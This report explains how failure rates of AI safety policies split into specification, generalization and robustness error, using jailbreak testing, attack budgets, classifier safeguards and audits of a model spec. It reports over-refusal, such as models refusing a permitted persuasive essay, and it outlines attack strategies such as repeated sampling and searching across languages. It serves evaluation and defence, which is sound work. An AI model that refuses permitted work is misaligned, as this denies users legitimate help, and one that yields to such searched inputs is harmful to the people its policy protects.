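# Why AI safety rules fail to hold: separating specification, generalization and adversarial robustness error

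## What it means to enforce a safety policy, and why one failure rate has several causes

A large language model is a program that responds to text with text. Developers train it on a large body of writing, then train it further to behave as they want. They want it never to produce certain replies, such as working instructions for a chemical weapon or a threatening letter to a named person. A safety policy defines which replies an application should allow and which it should block. Enforcing the policy means setting up the model and the software around it so that the blocked replies don't come out, whatever anyone types.

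Developers do not fully enforce their safety policies. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave, but the company acknowledges in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that the models in use do not yet fully match it. Researchers often report such failures as a single rate, such as 30% of attempted attacks succeeding. That rate measures how often the model failed, but not why. The developer may have defined the rule badly. Training may not have extended the rule to kinds of prompt missing from the training examples. Or the rule may have held well enough until someone searched patiently, with computing power, for inputs that defeat it.

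### From an intention to a deployed model

Enforcing a safety policy starts with the *intended rule*, which is the set of outputs the developer wants never to occur, whether or not anyone has written it down correctly. The *written rule* is the definition the developer actually uses to train and grade the model. It can be prose, a set of examples that people have labelled, or a classifier, which is a model (usually a smaller one) that sorts text into allowed and forbidden.

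A prose policy can include several kinds of guidance. OpenAI's Model Spec has hard rules, which no user or business customer can switch off, and defaults, which they can. For grey areas, it lists considerations to weigh and gives short worked examples of cases near a boundary. OpenAI considers "Be honest" a good value but not a complete decision procedure. It judges a rule to be good if one reader can write an answer to a realistic prompt and another can tell that the answer clearly follows or clearly breaks the rule, apart from judgement calls at the margins.

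Most models do not learn directly from the text of a policy. *PolicyAlign* (2026) explains that developers typically convert the policy into demonstrations, which are requests paired with good replies for the model to imitate, or into a reward signal, where a person or another model scores replies and training favours the high scorers. Classifiers usually learn indirectly too. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes the traditional method, in which staff collect thousands of examples of safe and unsafe content, label them under a policy, and train the classifier on the labels. This training does not include the policy text, so the classifier has to infer the line between safe and unsafe content from what the examples have in common. The gpt-oss-safeguard models instead take the policy text as input along with the content to be classified. A developer can therefore revise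 the policy without retraining the model, but each check is slower and costs more.

A company can also adopt a classifier that another organisation trained. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) points out that what an off-the-shelf classifier learned to flag may differ from what the company prohibits. By using the classifier, the company in effect adopts the other organisation's written rule, perhaps without ever reading it.

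Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a complete process for turning a written policy into a working safeguard. The developers write a "constitution", a list of principles defining allowed and disallowed content (recipes for mustard are allowed, recipes for mustard gas are not). They use a language model to generate many artificial requests and replies in each category, then add variety by translating some and rewriting others to resemble known attacks. They train two classifiers on this data, one to screen users' requests and one to screen the model's replies. Each step can introduce errors. The principles can omit a case, the artificial examples can leave out a case that the principles cover, and the classifier can learn a pattern that fits the examples without matching the principle behind them.

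OpenAI gives a similar account of why its models depart from the Model Spec. Training lags behind revisions to the document and sometimes accidentally teaches behaviour that contradicts it. Training also cannot cover every context that arises in real use, and a model can produce the right outputs in training for reasons that lead to wrong outputs in new situations. None of these causes involves an attacker, so a model can break its policy without anyone trying to make it do so.

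### Where enforcement can act

*Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan, 2024) separates defining a rule from enforcing it, and identifies three points at which enforcement can happen. Training changes the model so that it declines or answers differently. An input check inspects the prompt before it reaches the model, and blocks or rewrites it. An output check inspects the finished reply before the user sees it.

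The choice of where to enforce a policy matters because each point depends on something different. Training works only to the extent that the model generalises beyond the prompts in the training set. An input check has to recognise a problem from the question alone, and people can phrase a question in endlessly many ways. An output check examines the reply, which is what the rule restricts, so the wording of the question matters much less. But the check can be no better than the definition it applies, and a disguised reply may still get past it.

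In practice developers combine these measures. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), on the release of a model with unusually strong hacking ability, lists trained refusals, system-level classifiers, and later detection of misuse in the records. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* describes a probe that needs little compute, monitors the model's internal activity on all traffic, and passes suspicious exchanges to a more powerful classifier. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) sorts safeguards into those that act on data, on the model, on the system and on the surrounding ecosystem. A failure rate for a bare model and one for the same model behind two filters therefore measure different systems, even when both are reported under the model's name.

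Every one of these measures can also block too much. Anthropic's system card for its models Mythos 5 and Fable 5 defines over-refusal as refusing to respond to benign prompts. A model that refuses everything never breaks a rule but is useless, so a low failure rate means little without the over-refusal rate. Testers check for over-refusal with harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as how to kill a frozen computer process. *TAP* (2026) uses two public sets of such prompts, XSTest and OR-Bench.

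### Crisp rules and fuzzy rules

A *crisp rule* is one that a simple program can check without judgement. Kim and colleagues used the crisp rule "Never output the word purple", which a program can check by searching the reply for "purple".

A *fuzzy rule* is one that competent judges apply differently in borderline cases. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) illustrates why "Never help anyone make a biological weapon" is fuzzy when applied to real requests. To make a live vaccine, scientists must grow the pathogen it protects against. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, they isolated the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Two virologists of equal skill and goodwill could disagree about whether a model should explain a given step. At first, Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked and sent them to a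 less capable model, accepting that this would frustrate many legitimate users.

A rule's crispness is separate from how strict or sensible it is. OpenAI's hard rules allow no exceptions, yet people can still argue about which replies fall under them. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) imagine defining undesirable behaviour as any response that contains the word "hibiscus", which is precise but has no connection to safety.

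A developer can also write a crisp rule to stand in for a fuzzy intention, as when a forum that wants no harassment bans a list of insults. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) notes that deterministic rules such as keyword matches handle clear-cut cases well but struggle with satire and coded language. Making the rule crisp does not narrow the gap between the rule and the intention. That gap disappears only when the rule is the whole intention, as with "purple".

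### How testers measure failure

The *judge*, which may be a person, a program or another language model, decides whether a reply breaks the rule. Judges vary widely in what they check. One common program looks only for stock phrases of refusal and counts any reply without them as a violation, even if the reply is nonsense. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish the judge's verdict from the "oracle" criteria, their term for the verdict an ideal expert would give under the policy. Testers want to know what that expert would decide, but they have only the judge's verdicts to work with.

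The inputs are of two broad kinds. *Natural prompts* come from ordinary use or a fixed test set, and nobody has optimized them to break the rule. The other kind comes from an attack, which is a search for inputs that break the rule. The *attack budget* is what the attacker may use in that search: queries to the model, computation, time, or access to the model's internal workings. An *adaptive attack* is designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide written when most such work concerned image classifiers, considers testing only against non-adaptive attacks to be of very limited use. It borrows from cryptography the principle that defenders should assume the adversary knows how the defence works, because they cannot count on keeping the method secret.

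Carlini and colleagues also explain why searching and sampling give such different results. A tester can estimate how often a system fails on average by running it on a few hundred random inputs. But if the system fails on one in a billion random inputs, this test will almost certainly find no failures, and even a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of finding one. An attacker searches for bad inputs instead of sampling at random, so a failure's rarity offers little protection if the search can find it.

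The usual summary of an attack is the *attack success rate*, the share of attack goals that the judge counts as achieved, and the *defence success rate* is one minus that share. The unit is the goal (say, "obtain a forged reference letter") and not the single reply, as Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, stress. In the common version, with *n* goals and up to *K* attempts at each, a goal counts as achieved if any one of its attempts succeeds:

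attack success rate = (number of goals with at least one successful attempt) / *n*

Persistence alone can raise the measured attack success rate. If each attempt at a goal succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of *p* = 0.01, where the chance is 1% for one attempt and about 60% for ninety, though the model is no weaker on the ninetieth attempt than on the first. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) calls a lone success rate incomplete rather than wrong, which seems fair, since the rate is accurate for one attack, one budget and one judge. A defence may do worse against the next attack, so Kim and colleagues treat its success rate under any single attack as an upper bound on its real strength.

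### One figure and three possible causes

Suppose a bank runs a chatbot and wants it never to recommend a particular investment to a customer. Testers write 100 goals, each a recommendation they will try to get from the chatbot. The bank's compliance staff judge the replies by what the bank really wants, and find that the testers achieved 30 of the goals.

Perhaps the definition was bad. The people who labelled the training examples were told to mark a reply as advice if it told the customer to buy or sell, and the chatbot learned that rule. In the thirty replies, it mentions that people in the customer's position have tended to do well with a certain fund, but it never tells anyone to buy. Compliance staff call this advice, but the written rule permits it. The bank has to rewrite the definition, relabel its examples and retrain the chatbot. More training on the old labels would reinforce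 the mistake, and an output filter built on the old definition would let all thirty replies through.

Or perhaps the definition was sound but the training examples were too narrow. They all concerned shares, while the thirty goals on which the testers succeeded concern pensions. In that case the testers' elaborate phrasing made no difference, because a customer who asks about pensions in plain words gets the same recommendation. The bank would need to add examples from the subjects it left out, and rewriting the definition would not help.

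Now suppose that the definition is sound, the examples are broad, and no ordinary customer receives a recommendation. The testers used a program that tried thousands of variations on each request and kept refining whichever came closest to working. For thirty goals, it found one that worked. Adding more ordinary questions to the training set would change little, since the chatbot already handles those. The bank could train on the inputs that the search found, check outputs, limit repeated queries, or watch for accounts that make them. It would then have to test again with attackers who know what it changed. Giving the testers fewer attempts could also lower the measured failure rate, but without changing the chatbot.

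The bank can largely distinguish these situations with two easy comparisons. It can grade the same replies by both the written rule and the intended one, and it can resubmit the same requests in plain words. A careful bank would also check the judge. If a phrase-matching program had graded the replies instead of the compliance staff, some of the thirty "successes" might have been harmless replies that merely lacked an apology.

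Anthropic's later work on Fable 5 also repaired the definition, this time because the safeguard blocked too much. The company rewrote the classifier's constitution to exempt benign uses in detail, consulted internal and external experts, and retrained the classifier on new data produced from the revised text. Collecting more examples under the launch version of the constitution would have reproduced a boundary that Anthropic had deliberately set too wide.

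Real failure rates probably have a mix of these causes. Of the bank's thirty failures, a dozen might come from the definition (specification error), ten from missing examples (generalization error) and the rest from the search (robustness error). A developer who knew the size of each would know what to work on next.

A precise rule can remove specification error. If the rule is "never output the word purple", nobody can dispute the definition, and a program can judge every reply. Any remaining failures must come from training or from the attacker. Such a test may isolate robustness error, or it may also include some failure to generalize.

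The answer affects whether developers can rank rules by how hard they are to enforce. It would be useful to know, for example, how much harder it is to enforce a rule about dangerous biology than a rule about a single word. Raw attack success rates can't show this, because the rate for the biology rule also reflects disputes about what counts as dangerous biology, and the two models may have had different amounts of training and faced attackers with different budgets. According to Chouldechova and colleagues, any such ranking would need rates that estimate quantities it makes sense to compare, and each rate would have to be a valid measurement of its own quantity.

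## Splitting a failure rate into specification, generalization and robustness terms

A tester has to measure the same model several times and subtract the resulting failure rates from one another to find how much each cause contributes. Kim and colleagues write D* for the intended rule and D^ for the written one. They admit that their split between defining a rule and enforcing it is "not perfect".

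Enforcement in their sense covers both generalization error and robustness error. To separate the two, the tester also needs failure rates on the training prompts and on natural prompts. (Work on image classifiers makes a similar cut, between errors on ordinary images and the further errors that appear when someone alters the images slightly.)

### The identity

Write F(prompts, rule) for the share of prompts in some set whose replies break some rule. The rate that worries a developer most is F(attacked, D*), the share of attacked prompts whose replies break the intended rule. It can be written as a sum:

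F(attacked, D*) = F(training, D^) + [F(natural, D^) − F(training, D^)] + [F(attacked, D^) − F(natural, D^)] + [F(attacked, D*) − F(attacked, D^)]

The right-hand side is a telescoping sum. Each intermediate rate appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these rates cancel and leave only the left-hand side. For example, a hypothetical model might break the written rule on none of its training prompts, 2% of natural prompts and 30% of attacked prompts. If we grade the same replies to the attacked prompts by the intended rule, 41% fail.

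| Term | Subtraction | Percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Training residual | F(training, D^) | 0 |
| Generalization error | F(natural, D^) − F(training, D^) | 2 − 0 = 2 |
| Robustness error | F(attacked, D^) − F(natural, D^) | 30 − 2 = 28 |
| Specification error | F(attacked, D*) − F(attacked, D^) | 41 − 30 = 11 |
| Total | F(attacked, D*) | 41 |

The "three-way" split therefore has a fourth term, the training residual. A model can fail on prompts it was trained on, perhaps because training stopped early or because some labels contradicted others. Counting those failures as generalization error would lead developers to look for kinds of prompt missing from the training data, when the failing prompts were already included. In the example the residual is zero, so it can be left out. Some safeguards, such as a program that searches replies for a banned word, have no training prompts. For these,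 the first two terms merge into one, the failure rate on natural prompts.

The sum holds for any four numbers, so it is always true but proves nothing about causes. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) had this problem with an identity of the same form in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* They rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could, and found that image classifiers scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new photographs. They divided the drop into an effect of tuning classifiers to the old test set, an effect of differences between the old and new photographs, and sampling luck. The three parts had to add up to the drop, but for any single classifier they had no clear way to separate the effect of tuning from the effect of differences between the photographs.

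Comparing many classifiers helped explain the drop in scores. Recent classifiers lost less than older ones. If tuning to the old test set had caused the drop, the recent ones should have lost the most, since they came after years of such tuning. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder, and they could recover the old scores almost exactly by keeping only the easiest candidate images.

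Generalization error in a language model has the same ambiguity. Natural prompts may produce more failures than training prompts because they are a new kind of prompt, or merely because they are harder. The generalization term can even be negative if the developer trained on unusually difficult prompts and tested on easy ones.

A term also does not measure how many failures a repair would remove. The specification term comes from grading one fixed set of replies twice. If the developer corrected the written rule and retrained the model on it, the model would give different replies and an attacker would search again, so the failure rate under attack might fall by more or less than 11 points.

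### The order of the steps changes the answer

In the table above, the tester first moved from natural to attacked prompts, then switched from the written to the intended rule. The tester could equally have switched rules first. If 5% of replies to natural prompts break the intended rule, the four rates are as follows.

| | By the written rule | By the intended rule |
|---|---|---|
| Natural prompts | 2% | 5% |
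| Attacked prompts | 30% | 41% |

The failure rate rises from 2% to 41% in two steps, adding the attack and changing the rule, and their order affects how much of the rise counts as each type of error. If the attack comes first, robustness error is 28 points and specification error is 11. If the rule change comes first, specification error is 5 − 2 = 3 points and robustness error is 41 − 5 = 36. Both orders add 39 points to the initial 2%, but specification error accounts for more than a quarter of all failures in the first and about one in fourteen in the second.

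The same difficulty arises in dividing up other kinds of change. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) concerns banks that rerun a forecast with new inputs and want to know which input changed the result. Replacing the inputs in any order accounts for the whole change, but the order can materially affect the amount attributed to each input. *Axiomatic characterization of pointwise Shapley decompositions* (2023) finds no theoretical reason to prefer one order to another.

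The two calculations disagree by 8 points because the attack and the faulty definition reinforce each other. Changing the rule adds 3 points on natural prompts and 11 on attacked prompts. As Kim and colleagues note, an attacker can beat a defence by aiming for an output that lies in D* but not in D^, meaning one the developer wants to prevent but forgot to ban. An attacker who searches for such outputs will find more of them than ordinary users, who seldom come across them. These failures require both the omission and the search.

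Naszodi (2021), in *Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think*, recommends reporting such a joint effect separately. Her formula takes the final rate, subtracts the two rates with only one change made, and adds back the starting rate. Here that gives 41 − 30 − 5 + 2 = 8. She uses the example of instant coffee, which needs both powder and water. It would be arbitrary to credit the pleasure of drinking it to one or the other depending on which went into the cup first.

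The usual alternative is to average over the orders. Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues (2021), in *Why did the distribution change?*, use this method to explain shifts in data, borrowing it from the mathematician Lloyd Shapley's work on games in which players cooperate for a joint payoff. Let the players join one at a time, record how much each adds on joining, and average over every possible order of joining. The result, the Shapley value, is the only division that meets four conditions:

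- The shares add up to the whole payoff.
- Players who contribute equally to every group receive equal shares.
- A player who never adds anything receives nothing.
- If two games are added together, each player's shares are added too.

With the attack and the change of rule as the two players, specification error is (11 + 3)/2 = 7 points and robustness error is (28 + 36)/2 = 32 points. This splits the joint 8 points equally between the two errors.

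| Method | Residual | Generalization | Robustness | Specification | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change the rule last | 0 | 2 | 28 | 11 | – |
| Change the rule before the attack | 0 | 2 | 36 | 3 | – |
| Shapley average | 0 | 2 | 32 | 7 | – |
| Joint effect kept apart | 0 | 2 | 28 | 3 | 8 |

Averaging assigns half of the joint failures to the definition, but nothing about the model justifies that share. The average also depends on which steps the tester is willing to reorder. The tester could change the rule even earlier, while still looking at training prompts. If 1% of the replies to training prompts break the intended rule, that order gives 1 point for specification, 4 for generalization and 36 for robustness. Averaging all three orders gives 5, about 2.7 and about 33.3. The specification term for the same model, with the same behaviour, has therefore been 11, 7, 5, 3 and 1, depending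 on the method.

A tester can avoid much of this trouble by publishing the underlying rates with any attribution, so that readers can recompute the terms in whatever order suits their purpose. A bank worried about ordinary customers would want the 3 points by which its written rule understates failures on natural prompts. The 11 points are more relevant if it is worried about fraudsters.

The measured effects of defining a rule and enforcing it can interact. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) provides some evidence of this from graders, finding that the accuracy of automated judges depends on the particular combination of attack and model. *Position* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless describes making a model adhere to its developer's goals as "orthogonal" to specifying those goals. That seems right as a division of labour, because one team can write the policy while another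 makes the model follow it.

### Specification error has a sign

A written rule can be wrong in two directions. It can permit outputs that the developer wants to prevent, and it can ban outputs that the developer would accept. The specification term is the first share minus the second:

specification error = share of replies wrongly permitted − share of replies wrongly banned

Suppose the tester in the invented example collected one reply for each of 100 attacked prompts, and 25 of the replies violate both the written rule and the intended rule. Another 16 violate only the intended rule, and 5 violate only the written rule. That makes 25 + 5 = 30 violations under the written rule and 25 + 16 = 41 under the intended rule. The failure rates differ by 11 points, as before, but grading by the written rule gets 16 + 5 = 21 replies wrong.

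If the written rule passed 13 bad replies in 100 and failed 13 acceptable ones, the specification term would be zero and the rule would look perfect, despite grading 26 replies wrongly. A developer should therefore look at both kinds of error as well as the difference between them. Adding cases to the rule fixes the first kind, and adding exemptions fixes the second.

Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for an imperfect judge that applies equally well to an imperfect written rule. Let α be the true violation rate. Let TPR, the true positive rate, be the share of real violations that the written rule catches, and let FPR, the false positive rate, be the share of acceptable replies that it bans. The rate measured by the written rule is then, on average, TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α). Subtracting this from α gives

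specification error = (1 − TPR) × α − FPR × (1 − α)

The specification term changes with the true violation rate, even if the written rule's error rates stay the same. When violations are rare, there are many acceptable replies to ban by mistake and few violations to miss, so measuring violations by the written rule tends to overstate their rate. It tends to understate the rate when violations are common.

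*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a language model judges whether answers are correct. The judge accepts 30% of incorrect answers and rejects 10% of correct ones, so its score is right, on average, only when the true share of correct answers is 75%. Suppose a written rule has the same error rates, missing 30% of replies that break the intended rule and flagging 10% of those that don't. Its specification error is zero when 25% of replies are violations. If the true rate is 5%, as on the natural prompts in the example, the written rule reports 13%, and specification error is minus 8 points. At a true rate of 41%, it reports about 35%, and specification error is plus 6 points.

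Averaging over orders works badly here. The Shapley average of −8 and +6 is about −1, which makes the definition look nearly faultless even though it is misleading on both kinds of prompt.

Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026), in *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, raise this objection to Shapley averaging in general and find changes of sign in real data. They studied deaths among intensive-care patients and asked how much of the gap between men and women came from differences in the patients' condition on admission. Among patients with a moderately raised heart rate, these differences added 2.1 percentage points to men's mortality relative to women's when calculated in one order. In the other order they subtracted 0.7 points, though that figure was not statistically distinguishable from zero. A simple linear model produced at least one change of sign in 27 of 139 subsets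 of the patients, and the most complex model they tried did so in 76. Most of these changes were not statistically significant, so noise probably accounts for many of them. Quintero and colleagues advise always reporting the calculation in both orders.

Budhathoki and colleagues regard negative contributions as perfectly reasonable, which is true for specification error. A negative specification term means that the written rule is, on balance, stricter than the developer intended. This is sometimes deliberate, as with Fable 5's first biology safeguard.

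All of this assumes that someone can apply the intended rule. In practice the tester has to use a proxy, such as the majority verdict of several experts, and the experts' mistakes enter the specification term along with the rule's. Lee and colleagues show how to correct a judge's score, using a smaller sample that both the judge and human graders have marked. With the symbols above, the corrected violation rate is

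(measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

The correction works only if the judge does better than chance, and it needs more human labels as the judge's accuracy approaches chance. It also needs error rates that apply to the replies being judged. *A Coin Flip for Safety* compared several widely used judges with human labels for 6,642 replies and found that they agreed with the labels little more often than a coin toss would have. The labellers saw only replies that another automated judge had flagged as harmful, so the study measures false alarms much better than missed violations.

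### Each term depends on the prompts and the attack budget

Each of the four terms depends on the test as well as the model. Chouldechova and colleagues define what an attack success rate measures by the criterion for success, the distribution of goals, the conditions under which the attacker works, and how several attempts at one goal are combined. Changing any of these changes what the rate measures. In the telescoping sum, the tester deliberately changes the criterion and the conditions, one step at a time. If something else changes along the way, its effect is wrongly attributed to one of the terms.

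The goals of the prompts are the easiest thing to change by accident. Suppose the natural prompts are a sample of everything customers ask the bank's chatbot, mostly about opening hours and lost cards, while every attacked prompt is an attempt to get an investment recommendation. The natural failure rate will be tiny, and the robustness term will include the effect of changing the subject as well as the effect of the search. The comparison is better if the natural prompts express the attacker's own goals in plain words.

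The number of attempts also has to match. Suppose the natural rate of 2% comes from one reply per prompt, while the attacker gets fifty tries at each goal. If every natural prompt has a 2% chance of producing a violation on each try, fifty tries would yield at least one violation for 64% of prompts, more than double the attack's 30%. But if 2% of prompts fail every time and the rest never do, fifty tries would still give 2%. The single-reply rate cannot distinguish these cases, so the 28 points of robustness error might reflect a clever search or just repeated tries. Finding out which requires measuring the natural rate with the same number of tries.

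Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, draw a similar conclusion from a survey of 373 studies. They treat success rates for a single attempt, for many attempts and for attacks spread over a conversation as measures of different quantities, which a tester should not join into one curve for a model. Their framework for evaluation failures includes counterparts to the causes here, such as a poorly specified measure, a shift between training and use, and the pressure of optimization. They do not assume these are independent, and offer the framework as a checklist for designing studies instead of an equation. Anyone who uses it has to state which components they varied, which they held fixed and which they could not observe. Anyone who uses the telescoping sum needs to state the same things, even though its arithmetic is exact.

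The robustness term can take almost any value, depending on the attack budget. In one experiment with the word "purple", Kim and colleagues trained a model to resist inputs that an automated search had found. The trained model failed on 0.7% of natural prompts and on none of the prompts that carried fresh inputs from a search against its predecessor, so its robustness error was minus 0.7 points. When they ran the search again on the trained model itself, with the same rule and test questions, the model failed on every prompt and its robustness error rose to 99.3 points.

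Small technical choices also affect the measured failure rate. Beyer and colleagues ran one attack on one model under several reasonable setups. The success rate ranged from 71% to 85% as they varied details such as the template that formats a conversation and the numerical precision of the model. It fell to 47% when they removed the system message, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. If the natural rate is measured under one setup and the attacked rate under another, the robustness term will include any difference caused by the setups, which can be this large.

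They also warn about leakage between training and test data. A model trained on prompts from a public collection will look more robust than it is on that collection and on others like it. Leakage brings the failure rate on natural prompts closer to the rate on training prompts, so the telescoping sum underestimates generalization error.

Sampling error affects small terms most. Beyer and colleagues calculate that 75 successes in 150 trials are compatible with a true rate from about 42% to 58%. In the invented example, with 100 prompts of each kind, 2 failures on natural prompts are compatible with a true rate from about 0.2% to 7%. The specification error of 11 points has a margin of about 9 points either way. Collections of harmful prompts typically contain between 100 and 500 prompts. Many published results could therefore support a rough claim about robustness error but hardly any claim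 about generalization error.

### Attributing a single failure

Developers often have to explain a single bad reply without a table of failure rates. They can still work towards its cause by asking four questions in order.

A reply that doesn't break the intended rule is not a model failure, even if a classifier flagged it. If the written rule bans such a reply, the rule overreaches, and the case counts on the negative side of specification error.

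If the reply breaks the intended rule but the written rule permits it, the cause is specification error. The bank chatbot's hints about a certain fund are an example.

To check whether the failure recurs when someone asks in ordinary words, the developer should phrase the same request in several plain ways and try each several times. If prompts from the training set produce the failure, it is part of the training residual, and if only new ordinary prompts do, it is generalization error. A few tries are not enough to rule out recurrence, since even twenty independent tries without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of nearly 14%.

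*Does it occur only on inputs that someone searched for?* If so, it is robustness error, for that attacker and that budget.

A tally of answers to these questions will not exactly match the terms of the telescoping sum. In the invented example, the written rule permits 16 of the 41 violations, so those count as specification error. Suppose 2 of the other 25 also occur on plainly worded prompts. Those 2 count as generalization error, and the remaining 23 count as robustness error. The sum gave 11 for specification and 28 for robustness because it also counts the 5 acceptable replies that the written rule bans, subtracting them from specification and adding them to robustness. The tally is more useful for deciding what to repair because it counts only real violations.

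The order of the questions also affects how failures are classified. Of the 16 replies that the written rule doesn't cover, three might also turn up on plain prompts, while the other 13 appear only after a search. Those 13 count as specification errors if the question about the written rule comes first, and as robustness errors if the question about the search does. Both classifications are valid, since the developer could prevent these replies by extending the definition and enforcing it, or perhaps by making the search harder. The developer would do best to record them as having both causes.

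Ordinary inputs can also be hard to distinguish from searched-for ones. Beyer and colleagues note that training a model to be safe in one language does not guarantee that it will be safe in another. If a customer writes to the English-trained chatbot in Portuguese because that is their language, and gets a recommendation, the model has failed to generalize. An attacker who tries twenty languages before settling on Portuguese may send exactly the same words, and then it looks like a robustness failure. To classify the failure, the developer has to consider how likely an ordinary user is to send that prompt, which for this chatbot depends on who the bank's customers are.

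Repeated sampling raises a similar problem. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 prompts that an earlier study had classed as harmful and sent them, unaltered, to a version of Meta's Llama 2. They drew fifty replies to each prompt, with the model set to choose words much more randomly than usual. Their judge counted at least one reply as a success for 83% of the prompts. These could be counted as failures on natural prompts, because nobody had searched for better wording. But few ordinary users would ask the same question fifty times or have access to that setting, while an attacker with a modest budget could do both.

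## Specification error: when the written rule is not the intended one

A written rule can permit too much or ban too much. Its clauses can also conflict, so that no reply satisfies all of them, or its wording can be so loose that careful judges reach different verdicts on the same reply.

Rules that ban too little or too much are familiar in law. Schauer (1991), in *Playing by the Rules*, calls them under- and over-inclusive. According to a review by Judith Wagner DeCew, he does not consider them defective: a minimum drinking age of 21 still allows some people who cannot drink responsibly to drink, but that only raises the question of whether to revise it.

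Conflicting clauses and vague wording also make the telescoping sum unreliable, because it assumes that the written rule classifies every reply as either permitted or banned. If two clauses conflict, every reply breaks the written rule, and the model fails however well the developer trained it. That failure then appears in the sum as training residual or generalization error, although the fault is in the rule's text. If judges disagree about what the wording means, the failure rate under the written rule depends on the judge.

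### Clauses that conflict

Two clauses of a specification can each be sensible but conflict when both apply to the same request. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated such requests. They started from 3,307 values that Anthropic's Claude models had expressed in real conversations, drew random pairs, and had language models write requests that set the two values against each other. In one, a user about to face the company's board asks for a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to cloud computing will halve IT costs. A reply can hardly follow this instruction and also serve the business. Zhang and colleagues produced over 300,000 scenarios and tested twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI on them.

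A model scored every reply from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each of the two values. The measure of disagreement was the standard deviation of these scores across models, for whichever value gave the larger figure. Most of the models disagreed substantially on more than 70,000 scenarios.

They then checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's Model Spec, the only detailed specification a developer had published at the time. Three judge models read the whole document alongside each reply. A reply failed if most of the judges found it non-compliant or could not tell. All five models failed in 0.7% of the scenarios where their answers were most alike, and in 9.7% of those where their answers differed most.

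If five quite different answers all break the specification, perhaps no answer could have complied. Zhang and colleagues found cases that fit this explanation, such as requests for risky information that also has legitimate uses in research. Answering them breaks the Model Spec's safety principles, but refusing breaks its instruction to assume the best intentions.

The models tend to fail on the same scenarios. In a sample of 1,000 scenarios on which the five OpenAI models disagreed strongly, at least one model failed in 82.1% and all five failed in 5.1%. If the models had failed independently, all five would have failed in at most about 0.2%. Something about certain scenarios makes all five fail. It may be the text, but those scenarios may also just be hard for five models that one company trained in similar ways.

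*Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (Xie, Pawagi et al., 2026) raises a similar objection. OpenAI revises the Model Spec and its models on separate schedules, and outsiders do not know which version of the document shaped which model. Models may therefore disagree because of their training or abilities, even where the text is sound. The test can also miss real defects, because models do not disagree when they all resolve a conflict the same way.

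One of Zhang and colleagues' own examples supports the second half of this objection. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, even though the Model Spec tells models to present perspectives from any point on the spectrum of opinion. In a comparable Model Spec example about a tobacco company, the model should write the requested business plan without moral comment. The compliance check caught this case, but a search for disagreement alone would have missed it because the models all agreed.

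Xie and colleagues directly audited the text of the 18 August 2026 version of the Model Spec. They split it into 405 rules, each consisting of a situation and the behaviour required in it. Sections with higher authority override those with lower authority, so they looked only for conflicts between rules of equal authority. They sorted the rules into 32 groups by topic and had a language model examine each group five times. To report a conflict, the model had to describe a concrete situation in which both rules apply, explain why no reply could satisfy both, and show that nothing in the surrounding text resolves the conflict. This produced 13 candidates, and two human reviewers confirmed five of them.

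These requirements made a large difference. When Xie and colleagues gave the model the same groups and only asked for inconsistencies, it reported 221, of which three survived review. An exception, a worked example or the ranking of sections resolved most of the others. When they gave it the whole document at once, it reported 9 conflicts in one setup and 16 in another, and none were real. It repeatedly overlooked exceptions close to the passage it flagged. Zhang and colleagues' judges also worked from the whole document, so some of the violations they found may be mistakes of this kind.

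The five confirmed conflicts are rather ordinary:

- A user wants explanatory comments added to a piece of code, with only the code returned, and the code contains a syntax error. One rule tells the model to leave alone whatever the user did not ask to change, and another requires code that runs.
- A developer wants only the translation of a sentence that calls Canberra the capital of New Zealand, for a program to read. One rule forbids comment, and another tells the model to point out false premises.
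- A user asks for a fictional monologue in favour of legal slavery. One rule requires a clear statement that such violations of human rights are wrong, and another forbids the model to impose its own view on creative work.
- A local law requires the model to leave something out and also forbids it to admit the omission, which the Model Spec says it must do.
- A parent who has described putting a child at risk asks the model to say that she is not a bad mother. One rule allows polite reassurance and another forbids flattery.

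The last case seems weaker than the others because the first rule only permits the model to be polite, so a model that withholds the reassurance breaks neither rule. Still, OpenAI responded positively to all five reports and began discussing them internally.

An audit of this kind finds defects but doesn't estimate a failure rate. Five conflicts could affect many conversations or almost none, depending on how often users create the situations that trigger them. The audit also checks only whether the text is consistent with itself. A consistent specification could still permit something that OpenAI wants to prevent, and only someone who knows what OpenAI wants could find that out.

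### Wording that judges read differently

The three judges in Zhang and colleagues' study often disagreed about whether a reply followed the Model Spec. Of 5,000 replies, Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1%, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5% and OpenAI's o3 35.5%. Depending on the pair, two judges agreed on 67.5% to 76.8% of replies.
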